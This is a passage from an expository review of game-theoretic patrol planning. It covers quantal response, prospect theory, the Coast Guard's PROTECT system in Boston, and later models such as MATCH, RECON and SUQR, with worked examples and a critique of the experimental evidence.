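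In theory, a student who can read the exact probabilities off the screen should have an α of 0, yet intermediate values worked better in all three games that were not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about a plan that spreads the guards thinly over many doors, and a higher α concentrates the guards. That may be right, but α was then no longer measuring how little the attacker had seen, and a planner who set it based on how long the attacker had watched would have chosen the wrong value.

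### Quantal response

COBRA treats a target just inside the margin as a full threat and a target just outside it as no threat at all. Quantal response has no such edge. Every target has some chance of attack, and the chance rises smoothly with the attacker's expected utility:

q_i = exp(λU_i) / (the sum of exp(λU_k) over all targets k)

Here q_i is the probability that he attacks target i, and λ is the rationality parameter. If one target is worth a point more to him than another, he is exp(λ) times as likely to attack it, which is 2.7 times at λ = 1 and 1.7 times at λ = 0.55. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows without limit he becomes perfectly rational. The size of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the planner doubles every payoff, she has to halve λ to get the same predictions, so an estimate from a game scored from −10 to 10 is of little use for an airport whose payoffs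 are on a different scale.

McKelvey and Palfrey brought the model into game theory in 1995. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) applied it to patrol planning. Only the attacker makes errors, because a computer chooses the defender's plan. The program, BRQR (best response to quantal response), looks for the coverage probabilities that maximise the defender's average result, the sum of q_i × D_i over all targets.

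Suppose λ is 1 in the two-target game. Under the equilibrium plan the attacker is indifferent, so he attacks each target half the time and the defender averages about −4.06, the same as against an attacker who chooses at random. A higher λ would give the same result, because the formula splits a tie evenly however rational the attacker is.

She does better by lowering x. Her result at target 1 gets slightly worse, but target 1 becomes clearly the better choice for the attacker, and she loses less when he errs. He attacks target 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(16x − 10)). Her average result is highest at x ≈ 0.49, where he attacks target 1 about 90% of the time and she averages about −2.79. The table compares this plan with the others.

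| Plan | Perfectly rational attacker | Quantal response, λ = 1 | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, x = 0.625 | −1.875 | −4.06 | −6.25 |
| COBRA without anchoring, ε = 2, x just under 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.80 | −5 |
| Quantal response, x ≈ 0.49 | −2.55 | −2.79 | −4.9 |
| Maximin, x = 1/3 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |

COBRA and quantal response agree here only because of the values chosen for ε and λ. Both plans lower the defender's payoff by about two-thirds of a point against a perfectly rational attacker, and raise it by more than a point against one who errs.

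The average that BRQR maximises can have several local peaks, so the program searches uphill from 300 random starting points and keeps the best result. It may still miss the best plan, so it can't give agencies the kind of guarantee that DOBSS offers.

### Estimating λ from choices

The planner can estimate λ from people's past choices. Suppose 100 people play the two-target game at x = 0.5, where target 1 is worth 3 and target 2 is worth 1, and 80 of them attack target 1. The observed odds of attacking target 1 are four to one, and the formula gives odds of exp(2λ) to one, so the estimate of λ is half the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.69.

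With more targets and more games, no single λ will match every set of choices, and the planner uses maximum likelihood. She picks the value under which the observed choices would have been most probable. If N people play a game and N_i of them choose target i, the logarithm of that probability is

log L(λ) = λ × (sum of N_i × U_i) − N × log(sum of exp(λU_i))

and she adds up this quantity over all the games. The total has a single peak, so a simple search finds it. A game in which every target is worth the same to the attacker adds nothing, because the predicted choice is then even for any λ. This is awkward, since equilibrium plans tend to make several targets equally good. To learn how people err, the defender has to use some plans that give them a clearly better choice.

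Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) give the full account of the experiments with quantal response in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, an extended version of the 2011 paper. They first had 80 people play 35 versions of a guards-and-treasure game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and estimated λ at 0.55. The data from the 2010 student experiment gave 0.76, and they used both values in the main experiment.

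### Prospect theory and the web experiment

Quantal response had a serious rival in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. Its attacker makes no random errors, but he sees the gamble differently. With the standard settings, a gain of C points feels like C^0.88 and a loss of C points like −2.25 × C^0.88, so a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. He also misjudges probabilities, treating a probability p as

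π(p) = p^0.64 / (p^0.64 + (1 − p)^0.64)^(1/0.64)

which overstates small probabilities and understates large ones. He then weights the distorted payoffs by the distorted probabilities and attacks the target with the highest total, called its prospect.

The equilibrium plan fails even against an attacker who chooses the target with the higher prospect. In the two-target game at x = 0.625, the prospect is about 0.18 for target 1 and about 0.20 for target 2, so he attacks target 2 and the defender loses 6.25.

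In the web game, three guards protected eight gates, and players saw the exact coverage probability of each gate. To make the test fair, Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff sets, sorted them into four clusters by features such as how far the two sides' interests conflicted, and discarded those for which the competing models recommended nearly the same plan. They took one set from near the centre of each cluster and added the three non-zero-sum sets from the 2010 study. Those three all fell in the same cluster, so the earlier evidence for COBRA came from a narrow range of games.

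The experiment tested ten plans on each of the seven sets: DOBSS, maximin, COBRA, four based on prospect theory and three based on quantal response. The prospect-theory plans used either the standard settings or settings fitted to the preliminary data, each with or without a near-best margin like COBRA's. Each person played 40 games and learned the results only at the end.

The quantal-response plans did best overall. All three beat maximin significantly in every set and DOBSS in all but one. They beat COBRA in five of the seven sets, though in one of those the λ = 0.76 plan's advantage was significant only at the 10% level. In the other two sets, they did not differ significantly from COBRA. Among the prospect-theory plans, the one with the standard settings and a margin came closest. It did significantly worse than the quantal-response plans in four sets and about as well in the other three.

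One set had the same payoffs as the 2010 game in which DOBSS did so badly. Yang and colleagues published each plan and the share of players who chose each gate, and the defender's results follow from those figures:

| Plan | Average result against the players | Result at the worst gate |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | −1.3 | −5.0 |
| Maximin | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| COBRA | −0.8 | −5.0 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | −0.6 | −4.3 |
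| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | −0.5 | −4.2 |

The quantal-response plan does better by giving the attacker an obvious choice that does the defender little harm. DOBSS covers gate 3 with probability 0.45, which makes it worth about 1.4 to the player, no better than five other gates. The plan for λ = 0.76 cuts that coverage to 0.16. Gate 3 is then worth about 3.7 to the player, far more than any other gate, but the defender loses only about half a point from an attack there. About 39% of players chose it. The plan moves most of the freed guards to gates 1 and 8, where an attack would hurt the defender badly.

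The models also differed in how well they predicted individual choices, though less than the defender's results might suggest. About 67% of players did not choose the gate that DOBSS predicted, and 71% did not choose the one that prospect theory predicted. Quantal response gives the highest probability to the same gate that DOBSS predicts, so it is no better at predicting the most likely choice, but it is better at predicting how the other choices spread out. On a measure of distance between predicted and actual shares, where lower is better, it scored about 0.22 and DOBSS 0.76. Any model that puts all its weight on one gate will do badly on this measure when players choose different gates, but a defender needs to know the spread in order to plan. Only about 35% of players chose a gate outside COBRA's near-best set.

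### Errors that are not random

Some players made the error of choosing an unguarded gate for a small but certain reward. With the DOBSS plan in the table above, nearly a third chose one of the two gates that no guard ever covered, which guaranteed them a single point. In another set, COBRA left a gate unguarded because its reward was only one point, which put it outside the margin. About 14% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points when that gate was attacked.

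Yang and colleagues added a term to quantal response for this attraction to the least-guarded target. The fitted term roughly doubles the odds of attacking that target, compared with what its expected utility alone would suggest. They then picked four new sets of payoffs to distinguish the new model from the old. In two of them, the plain quantal-response plans almost completely exposed a gate where a successful attack would mean a large loss for the defender, and the modified plan did significantly better. In the other two, the least-guarded gate mattered little to her, and the plans performed about equally.

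In one of the games, players departed far from the plain model. Under the λ = 0.76 plan, gate 4 was worth about 5 points to the player and the thinly guarded gate 3 about 0.65, so the formula makes gate 4 nearly thirty times as likely a choice. But 58% of players chose gate 4 and 16% chose gate 3. When the modified plan put more guards on gate 3, nobody chose it. The players seem to have been avoiding risk. λ alone can't represent that, because it makes an error less likely the more points the attacker loses by it, whichever target he chooses.

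### Five glimpses of the guards

Players in the web experiments knew the exact coverage probabilities, which few real attackers would. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) showed players only five sample postings. They also added anchoring to quantal response, so that the modelled attacker chooses imperfectly based on the coverage probabilities he believes rather than the true ones.

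In a first round, 33 people played all the games, and in each of the four sets of payoffs some version of COBRA did better than DOBSS. The researchers re-estimated the parameters from these choices. Without anchoring, λ was only 0.12, compared with 0.55 and 0.76 in the earlier work. People who have seen five postings look much less rational when the analyst judges their choices against probabilities they could not have known. A gate guarded 15% of the time has about a 44% chance of being unguarded in all five postings.

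In a second round, with 19 people on two of the sets and 18 on the other two, the best version with anchoring beat plain quantal response in all four sets and COBRA in three, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers picked the best of several α settings after the fact, which makes the anchored model look better than a planner could expect it to perform. The best settings were near 0.55, the value they had estimated from the first round, which gives the method some support.

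The fourth set of payoffs showed the risk of a low λ. A planner who sets λ to 0.12 assumes that the attacker chooses almost at random, so she has little reason to cover a gate just because it attracts him. Her plan covered gate 4 only 15% of the time, though it was worth 9 points to the attacker, and half of the 18 players attacked it. Her expected payoff from an attack there was −2.24, compared with −0.81 under the plan for λ = 0.76. The low λ had correctly described players who had little information, but not players who had an obviously good target.

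### Whether volunteers can stand in for terrorists

Pita (2012) defends the use of ordinary people in these experiments in his doctoral thesis, *The Human Element*, which also presents COBRA's successor, MATCH. He cites research that finds no common mental illness among terrorists, and Louise Richardson, who describes normalcy as their main shared characteristic. He argues that terrorists plan carefully and try to get the most from an attack, but have limited time, limited information and ordinary human minds. He concludes that experiments on the general public should point in the right direction, and should apply even more readily to common criminals, who are a varied group.

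This answers the objection that terrorists are too irrational to model. It is weaker evidence that they would make the same errors as the volunteers, who spent about 28 minutes on 40 games, or some 40 seconds on each, and earned or lost a cent a point. A group planning an attack may spend months on one decision, discuss it among several people and drop any option that looks doubtful, which should make careless errors rarer. But the volunteers read the payoffs and often the exact probabilities off a screen, while a terrorist has to work them out, which should make errors more likely. The experiments can't show which of these effects is larger.

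The experiments also can't reveal errors in estimating an attacker's payoffs, because the researchers set each player's payoffs and knew them except for his attitude to risk. At an airport, the payoffs come from interviews with the police, so what looks like an attacker's mistake may be the police's mistake about what he wants. Pita notes research finding that terrorists tend to avoid risk, and proposes experiments with risk-averse people. The players' attraction to unguarded gates suggests that risk aversion would affect the results.

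Yang and colleagues concede that neither the laboratory conditions nor the volunteers match the real setting. They argue that the models rest on features of human choice that many other studies support, and that an agency could start with settings close to the standard equilibrium and adjust them as it gathered evidence. Adjusting the settings this way is reasonable where offenders strike often, but attacks on airports are too rare to provide much evidence.

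The students and the web players behaved differently, although they faced the same payoffs and nearly identical DOBSS plans and both knew the coverage probabilities. The defender averaged −2.19 against the students and about −1.3 against the web players. Some of that gap is probably chance, since only 40 students played, but it is a reason to doubt that a λ measured on either group would be right for a terrorist. There is much stronger evidence against DOBSS's assumption that attackers break ties in the defender's favor, since neither group reliably did so.

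## 2011–2013: Coast Guard port patrols and a fixed estimate of attacker error

On 4 April 2011, the US Coast Guard began a two-month trial of computer-generated patrol schedules in Boston harbour, according to the university press release *From airports to ocean* (2011). The schedules came from a program called PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), which Boston kept after the trial. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes the program as the first real-world use of quantal response, the laboratory model in which the attacker favours better targets but sometimes errs.

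Laboratory experiments had produced estimates of λ for students and web players. Nobody had a record of attacks on Boston harbour that could be used to estimate λ for terrorists, so the planners had to choose a value by judgement.

The Coast Guard's Atlantic command had found the Los Angeles airport system in a literature review while looking for such a tool. It considered every port in the country as a test site and picked Boston for its simple, confined geography and its mix of critical sites, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*.

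### Patrol areas and activities

In the first design, each target was a separate stop and a boat could go from almost any target to any other, which required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets. The design also didn't account for crews often being able to watch several targets from one spot, and it seemed like micromanagement to the Coast Guard. The researchers therefore grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A patrol starts in the area that contains the base, moves between neighbouring areas and returns to base within a time limit.

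In each area the crew questions people, observes, or just passes through. A longer activity is more likely to stop an attack but leaves time for fewer areas. PROTECT gives each activity an effectiveness, the probability that it would stop an attack on a target in that area. If the defender gets 150 when an attack fails and −50 when it succeeds, her expected payoff from an attack is 50 when the activity has an effectiveness of 0.5. Coverage probability therefore has a slightly wider meaning than at the airports. If a target gets that activity on 40% of patrols and nothing on the rest, its x_i is 0.2, and the formulas for U_i and D_i work as before. PROTECT based the effectiveness values on how long each activity takes, since there were no attacks to measure them against.

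The number of possible patrols grows very quickly with the time limit. PROTECT merges patrols that include the same areas and activities in a different order, and drops any patrol that another patrol matches or beats everywhere. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, these two steps cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes. Once the program has chosen the areas and activities, it randomly picks their order and the hour when the patrol starts.

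Merging patrols in this way assumes that the order does not matter to the attacker. That is reasonable if he studies the odds for weeks and then commits to a target, but less so if he watches from the quay and strikes as soon as the boat has passed. Shieh and colleagues leave attackers who watch in real time to later work.

### How PASAQ finds a plan

The defender's average result against a quantal-response attacker is the sum of exp(λU_i) × D_i divided by the sum of exp(λU_i). Covering one target more heavily changes the chance of attack at all the others. The problem is not convex and can have several peaks, so BRQR could miss the best plan. BRQR also could not require that coverage come from routes a boat could follow.

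Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, present the solver that PROTECT uses, called PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response). Instead of searching for the best plan directly, it asks a series of yes-or-no questions: is there a plan that gives the defender an average of at least r? Multiplying through by the bottom of the fraction turns the question into whether some plan satisfies

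sum over all targets of exp(λU_i) × (D_i − r) ≥ 0

Each term now depends on the coverage of only one target, which makes the problem much easier to handle.

In the two-target game with λ = 1, the defender's best average lies between −10 and 0. The solver repeatedly halves this range by testing whether she can get the midpoint, and stops when the range is narrower than a chosen width, ε. The first two tests find that she can get −5 but not −2.5, and the next three find that she can get −3.75, −3.125 and −2.8125. After these five tests, the range is −2.8125 to −2.5, and the true figure is about −2.79.

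Each question still involves nonlinear functions of coverage. PASAQ divides the coverage of each target into K equal steps and approximates each function with a straight line over each step. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, the same kind of problem that DOBSS solves, and it can include the constraints on boat routes.

Yang and colleagues prove that the plan falls short of the best one by at most

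2 × C1 / K + (C2 + 1) × ε

where C1 and C2 depend on the payoffs and λ. The planner can therefore make the error as small as she likes with a large enough K and a small enough ε, which BRQR could not promise. But both constants include the exponential of λ times the widest gap between the attacker's payoffs at any one target. In Boston his payoffs ran from −5 to 10. If a single target spanned that whole range, the factor at λ = 1.5 would be exp(22.5), or about 6 billion, and the bound would be useless for any K that a computer could handle.

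The test results are more reassuring. On random games with λ = 0.76, PASAQ with more than ten steps did almost as well as GOSAQ, a companion method that provably gets within ε of the best plan when there are no route constraints. With constraints, PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 permitted assignments in under four minutes, and its plans were clearly better than BRQR's.

### Choosing λ without attacks

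Shieh and colleagues chose quantal response because it had beaten competing models in laboratory experiments. They also report that advice from Coast Guard headquarters and from the service's mock-attacker team led them to give up the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker. The researchers had explained to the Coast Guard what the older algorithms assumed, and the mock attackers, whose job was to think like terrorists, apparently did not find it believable.

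The team then chose λ, and *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) gives the fuller account of how. The Coast Guard's experts ruled out λ = 0, which means the attacker picks at random, and λ = infinity, which means he never errs. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 already put nearly all his probability on one target, while one with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random. Experts on terrorist behaviour recommended a broad range, so the team settled on 0.5 to 4.

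They then tried a series of values within that range. For each, they computed the best plan and averaged its results against attackers whose λ was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 4. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average.

The table gives the defender's average result in the two-target game when she plans for one λ and the attacker has another.

| Plan | Attacker's λ = 0.5 | Attacker's λ = 1.5 | Attacker's λ = 4 | Average |
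|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for λ = 0.5, x ≈ 0.445 | −3.10 | −2.80 | −2.78 | −2.89 |
| Best for λ = 1.5, x ≈ 0.515 | −3.22 | −2.61 | −2.43 | −2.75 |
| Best for λ = 4, x ≈ 0.565 | −3.50 | −2.84 | −2.25 | −2.86 |

The middle plan comes out ahead here too, because it never does much worse than the best plan against any of the three attackers. The calculation contains no information about which attacker is real. Likewise, the figure of 1.5 in Boston follows from the range, the payoffs and the decision to weight every value in the range equally, and is not an estimate of how often terrorists err. A more cautious defender might have picked the plan whose worst result is least bad, which in this table is the one for λ = 0.5.

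The chosen value, λ = 1.5, implies a fairly sharp attacker, who is about 4.5 times as likely to attack a target as one worth a point less to him. At the values measured in the web experiments, 0.55 and 0.76, he would be about twice as likely. The payoff scales were roughly comparable, with 15 points between the attacker's best and worst payoffs in Boston and up to 20 in the experiments. The experiments cannot show whether a terrorist group would choose that much more carefully than the players did. Shieh and colleagues list the choice of λ as an open problem.

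### Simulated attackers

Since λ was uncertain, the researchers tested PROTECT's plan against simulated attackers with values of λ from 0 to 6. They compared it with DOBSS's plan for a perfectly rational attacker, the best plan against an attacker who picks at random, and a plan that made every patrol schedule equally likely. The last two did well at λ = 0 but got much worse as λ rose. PROTECT's plan beat DOBSS's throughout the range the experts had thought plausible, not only near 1.5.

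PROTECT's advantage must eventually disappear as the attacker makes fewer errors. The Boston game was zero-sum, so DOBSS's plan was also the maximin plan, and no other plan does better against an attacker who never errs. PROTECT has a lower guaranteed payoff but a better average result against an attacker who does err.

They then added three kinds of noise, averaging 200 random samples for each. The first was error in the attacker's estimate of coverage. If the defender covered a target with probability p, the attacker might believe any value within 0.1 of p, or within 0.2 in the harsher version. This made PROTECT's plan do better. For example, if the defender loses 2 when the attacker hits his favourite target and 1 when he hits the next one, an attacker who overestimates the coverage of the favourite may switch, which reduces her loss to 1. If he underestimates it, he still attacks the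 favourite. DOBSS's plan gains little from such errors because it leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender loses about the same whichever he picks.

That tie becomes a weakness when the patrols themselves depart from the plan. In the second test, the actual coverage of each target differed from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2, as it might if crews were called away to other duties. Both plans did worse, and PROTECT's plan beat DOBSS's at every value of λ tested.

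A rough calculation shows why. Suppose five targets tie under DOBSS's plan, and the attacker's two payoffs at each are 15 points apart. An error of up to 0.1 in coverage then raises or lowers each target's value to him by up to 1.5 points. If he sees the actual coverage and picks the best target, he gains a point on average, and the defender loses a point. The more targets tie, the more likely it is that at least one has less coverage than planned. Under PROTECT's plan, an attack usually hurts the defender most at only one target. If that target is much worse for the defender than the others, the attacker goes there whatever the errors, and the errors cancel out over many samples.

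This only works if the attacker can see the lapses. If crews miss visits unpredictably and he knows only the planned odds, the errors average out under either plan. The result therefore matters most for habits that someone could notice after watching for a few weeks, such as regularly skipping an awkward corner of the harbour.

The third test changed the attacker's payoffs at random without telling the defender. Both plans did better, and PROTECT's was still the better of the two. In a zero-sum game, the attacker prefers the target that hurts the defender most, so if his preferences shift, he tends to move to a target that hurts her less.

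All of these tests used attackers who follow the quantal response formula, as PROTECT assumes, so only the value of λ was in doubt. The tests show that 1.5 did not need to be exactly right, but they did not cover other kinds of error, such as the web players' attraction to unguarded gates.

Under the zero-sum assumption, the attacker's mistakes also can't hurt a defender who follows DOBSS's plan, which removes the problem that had made quantal response look most useful. In the zero-sum version of the two-target game, planning for λ = 1.5 only moves x from 0.625 to about 0.636. If the attacker's λ really is 1.5, the defender's average loss falls from 1.75 to 1.74, while her worst possible loss rises to 1.82. She can gain more in a harbour with more targets, but still by exploiting the attacker's errors rather than by protecting herself against them.

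An and colleagues say they made the game zero-sum for simplicity. A risk analysis firm had valued Boston's targets by economic damage and deaths and injuries, and separate payoffs for the attacker would have required more interviews and guesswork. PASAQ can handle games that are not zero-sum, and the Coast Guard proposed to drop the assumption later.

### The evidence from Boston harbour

The Coast Guard also evaluated PROTECT in use. The most solid evidence comes from patrol records before and after its introduction. Under the old schedules, patrols were few on one day of the week and spiked on another. A valuable area might get more visits than a less valuable one on some days and fewer on others. Under PROTECT, no day had so few patrols, and more valuable areas got more visits than less valuable ones all week. Defense Media Network reports that the boats exceeded the service's required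 number of visits without extra crews or boat hours.

These records show that crews followed the schedule and that it removed a pattern an attacker could have used. But the evaluation compared PROTECT with hand-made schedules, not with a DOBSS schedule, so it can't show that quantal response did better than the older assumption would have. Any program that weighted targets by value and randomised the rest would probably have removed the same pattern. The researchers also blurred the visit counts on their charts for security, and the patrol areas changed between the two periods, so an outsider can't work out how much coverage any one site gained.

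Some officers doubted that the schedule was random. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. With 60 starts spread at random over 24 hours, about two hours should go unused, so the gap was what chance would produce. The researchers still had to write a briefing on probability to explain it. Another officer asked why boats kept returning to the same area, which was worth about ten times as much as the areas they rarely visited.

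The mock-attacker team's assessment bears more directly on how an attacker would respond. The team considered what people with ties to al-Qaeda would want, know and be able to do, and judged that the patrols would deter them better under PROTECT. The published accounts give no scores and do not describe how the team reached this judgement. The team was also not independent, since it had helped persuade the researchers to change the model and had given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol. Its judgement still has some value because its members were trained to look for weaknesses, but it is expert opinion, not based on observing attackers.

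Reports of illicit activity are the weakest of the three. Shieh and colleagues write that there were no documented reports before PROTECT and that crews reported "more illicit activities" afterwards. The 2013 account by An and colleagues changes "more" to "some", and neither account gives a number. More reports could mean crews were catching more, looking harder, or working when more was going on. Crews had new activities to perform and new guidance from the mock attackers, and both accounts credit the improvement to the guidance and PROTECT together. The admiral in charge of the district said the new patrols had become a source of pride for his crews, which could also have made them more alert. The model also does not describe smugglers or thieves in a harbour.

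Local people noticed the boats. One industry partner said that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, and *R&D Center Delivers Big Punch* (Evans, Nassar and colleagues, 2016) quotes a water-taxi operator who asked where all the boats had come from, although the number of boats had not changed. This impression may have deterred would-be attackers if they shared it, but people who were often on the water may simply have noticed that the boats now came at unfamiliar times.

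### New York, Los Angeles and after

The project's focus moved to New York, a larger and more complicated port, in February 2012. A year later the Coast Guard deployed PROTECT at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013). The deployment may have been provisional, since the Coast Guard's programme manager said at the time that the service was still vetting the software, which it hoped to extend to the rest of the country's 361 ports.

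It is unclear whether any port still uses PROTECT. The U.S. Coast Guard writes on an undated web page that its Boston station "continues using PROTECT", but the same wording appears on a Coast Guard page archived in October 2012. Evans and colleagues, writing in 2016, credit PROTECT with changes to the Coast Guard's manual for maritime security operations and say it helped lead to more randomised security work in ports. By their account, the idea of randomising patrols may have spread further than the software.

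Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, counts six past years of use and projects four more, which suggests that the program was still running around 2017. He puts its cost at $710,000 and its median net benefit at about $35.5 million. The benefit estimate assumes that PROTECT made the port less vulnerable to attack, but the evidence from Boston doesn't measure by how much. Maya also worked at the University of Southern California centre that funded PROTECT, so his estimate is not independent.

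## 2012–2015: Bounding the attacker's mistakes or fitting them to data

The Coast Guard's planners had no attacks on Boston harbour to estimate λ from, so they chose a value by judgement. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, argued that a defender in this position should limit her losses from the attacker's mistakes instead of trying to predict them. Their program, MATCH, beat the quantal-response program BRQR in a large experiment with human players. A year later, a group including two of the same researchers responded with a better model of the mistakes, and plans based on it beat MATCH.

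### A limit that grows with the mistake

MATCH plans for an attacker who picks his best target, but it also limits the defender's loss if he picks another. Her extra loss can be at most β times what he gives up by choosing the worse target, where β is a number the planner sets. If β is 2, she can lose up to two extra points for every point he gives up.

Let k be the attacker's best target and G the result the defender plans on. MATCH makes G as large as possible, subject to

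G ≤ D_k

G − D_j ≤ β × (U_k − U_j)

where the lower condition holds for every other target j that she does not cover all the time. Unlike COBRA, which guards every near-best target up to a fixed margin, MATCH has no sharp cut-off. A mistake that costs the attacker almost nothing can cost the defender almost nothing extra, and the limit loosens steadily as his mistakes get worse.

In the two-target game, target 1 is the attacker's best choice as long as x is below 0.625. If he hits target 2 instead, he gives up 10 − 16x, and the defender's extra loss is

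D_1 − D_2 = −5(1 − x) + 10x = 15x − 5

With β = 1, her extra loss when he switches from target 1 to target 2 must not exceed what he loses by switching, so 15x − 5 ≤ 10 − 16x, which gives x ≤ 15/31, or about 0.484. More coverage of target 1 helps her as long as he attacks it, so she chooses the maximum. She then loses 2.58 if he attacks target 1 and 4.84 if he attacks target 2. The difference is 2.26, which is also the amount he loses by switching.

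The same steps for any β give x = (5 + 10β) / (15 + 16β), so the planner can move smoothly between the two older plans:

| β | x | Result if he hits target 1 | Result if he hits target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximin plan) | 0.333 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.435 | −2.83 | −4.35 |
| 1 | 0.484 | −2.58 | −4.84 |
| 2 | 0.532 | −2.34 | −5.32 |
| Very large (equilibrium plan) | 0.625 | −1.875 | −6.25 |

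MATCH's plan for β = 1 is almost the same as the quantal-response plan for λ = 1, which sets x to about 0.49. Against an attacker who follows quantal response with λ = 1, the defender averages about −2.79 with either plan. The plans differ more when the defender assumes the attacker has poor judgement. The quantal-response plan cuts x to about 0.26 at λ = 0.1 and leaves target 1 unguarded at λ = 0, whereas MATCH never takes x below the maximin value of 1/3, however low β is. If the defender has underestimated the attacker, she loses much less with MATCH.

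Pita and colleagues see an advantage in β because, unlike λ, it need not change from one game to the next. That holds in the laboratory, where both sides' payoffs use the same scale. But β relates the attacker's payoffs to the defender's, and at a real airport the police assign both. If they score their own losses in lives and the attacker's gains in publicity, β = 1 has no natural meaning, and the planner again has to choose β by judgement. MATCH also still depends on estimates of what the attacker wants.

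### MATCH against quantal response

Pita and colleagues compared the two programs in 104 games, whereas no earlier study had used more than ten. They reused the web game with eight gates and three guards, and 363 people played 8,823 games. The researchers excluded anyone who did not choose the clearly best gate in two trial games.

In the four games taken from earlier work, the two programs gave very similar plans, never more than 12.6 percentage points apart at any gate. Even so, MATCH did significantly better in two of them, with no significant difference in the other two.

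For the remaining 100, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of payoffs in which the two sides' interests ranged from unrelated to almost directly opposed. They picked 100 with plans ranging from nearly identical to very different. They left β at 1 throughout and set λ to 0.75, close to an estimate from earlier experiments. At the 5% significance level, MATCH performed better in 42 of these games and BRQR in 6, while 52 showed no significant difference.

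The researchers then tested whether quantal response predicted how the players would spread across the gates. A goodness-of-fit test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 games. Each game had only 25 to 42 players, too few for the test to reliably detect small errors, so the errors must often have been large. BRQR had little advantage even in the 17 games where the test did not reject the model, winning three while MATCH won two.

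BRQR may have lost to MATCH because its λ came from a small set of earlier games. To test this, Pita and colleagues took 15 of the 42 games that MATCH had won and re-estimated λ for each from the choices people had made in it. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. Each estimate used a few dozen players, so chance explains some of the spread, but probably not most of it. A λ estimated from a handful of games could therefore be badly wrong for the next one, and pooling more games would only have given a better estimate of the average.

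With the new values, 41 people played all 15 games again. MATCH won 8, and the other 7 showed no significant difference. BRQR would probably have done somewhat better even with the old values, because the researchers had chosen only games that MATCH had won, and some of those wins were probably luck. The fit was no better. The test rejected quantal response in all 15 games, even when λ was estimated separately for each, so the formula was wrong as well as the original value of λ.

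### Errors in patrols, observation and payoffs

MATCH deals with the attacker's mistakes in choosing a target, while another group of methods deals with earlier errors, in how the defender carries out the plan and how the attacker observes it. *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games* (Jain, Yin and colleagues, 2011) analyses RECON, a program that Yin and colleagues had introduced the same year. The planner specifies how far actual coverage of a target might stray from the plan, and how far the attacker's impression might stray from actual coverage. RECON then finds the plan with the best worst-case result within those limits.

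In the two-target game, suppose the attacker can misjudge the coverage of each target by up to 0.1. He might then overrate the appeal of target 2 and underrate that of target 1, so the defender must set x just under 0.525 to ensure he still prefers target 1. She loses about 2.38, compared with 1.875 if he sees coverage perfectly. If he sees coverage accurately but the patrols deviate from her plan by up to 0.1 at each target, she chooses the same x but can lose about 2.88. This loss is larger because missed patrols can leave the target he attacks less protected, as well as change which target he attacks.

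The same method works for errors in the payoffs. If the defender knows only that an unguarded target 2 is worth between 3 and 5 to the attacker, instead of exactly 4, she has to allow for 5, so she sets x just under 0.588 and loses about 2.06. Jain and colleagues leave this kind of error to other work and suggest that a single program might eventually handle every kind of error.

In simulated games with 80 targets and errors of up to 0.1 in both patrols and observation, RECON's worst result averaged −0.7, compared with −4.1 for the maximin plan, −8.0 for the equilibrium plan and −8.4 for COBRA. RECON was certain to do best on this measure because it optimises exactly this worst case. In a more realistic simulation, the attacker watched 100 postings of the guards and then picked the target that looked best. With ten targets, RECON averaged 0.56 when the planner allowed for errors of 0.01 and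 −0.73 when she allowed for errors of 0.1, while COBRA averaged −0.15. PROTECT's designers had found that random errors in the attacker's observation helped the defender on average, so a planner who prepares for the worst possible errors can easily be too cautious.

### Weighing coverage, reward and penalty separately

After MATCH outperformed BRQR, it was unclear whether modelling the attacker's mistakes was worthwhile. *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) asked this question and suggested why BRQR had lost. People do choose with some randomness, as quantal response assumes, but the randomness may not centre on expected utility.

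Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested that idea with a model called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. It keeps the quantal-response formula but replaces the attacker's expected utility with a simple score:

S_i = w_1 × x_i + w_2 × (reward at target i) + w_3 × (penalty at target i)

The reward is the attacker's payoff if no guard is there, and the penalty, a negative number, is his payoff if one is. He attacks target i with probability proportional to exp(S_i). There is no separate λ, because the size of the weights already determines how strongly he favors targets with higher S_i. The researchers fitted the weights by maximum likelihood to the choices of 33 people in ten of Pita's games, and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. By these weights, adding ten percentage points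 of coverage to a target deters as many players as cutting its reward by about 2.7 points.

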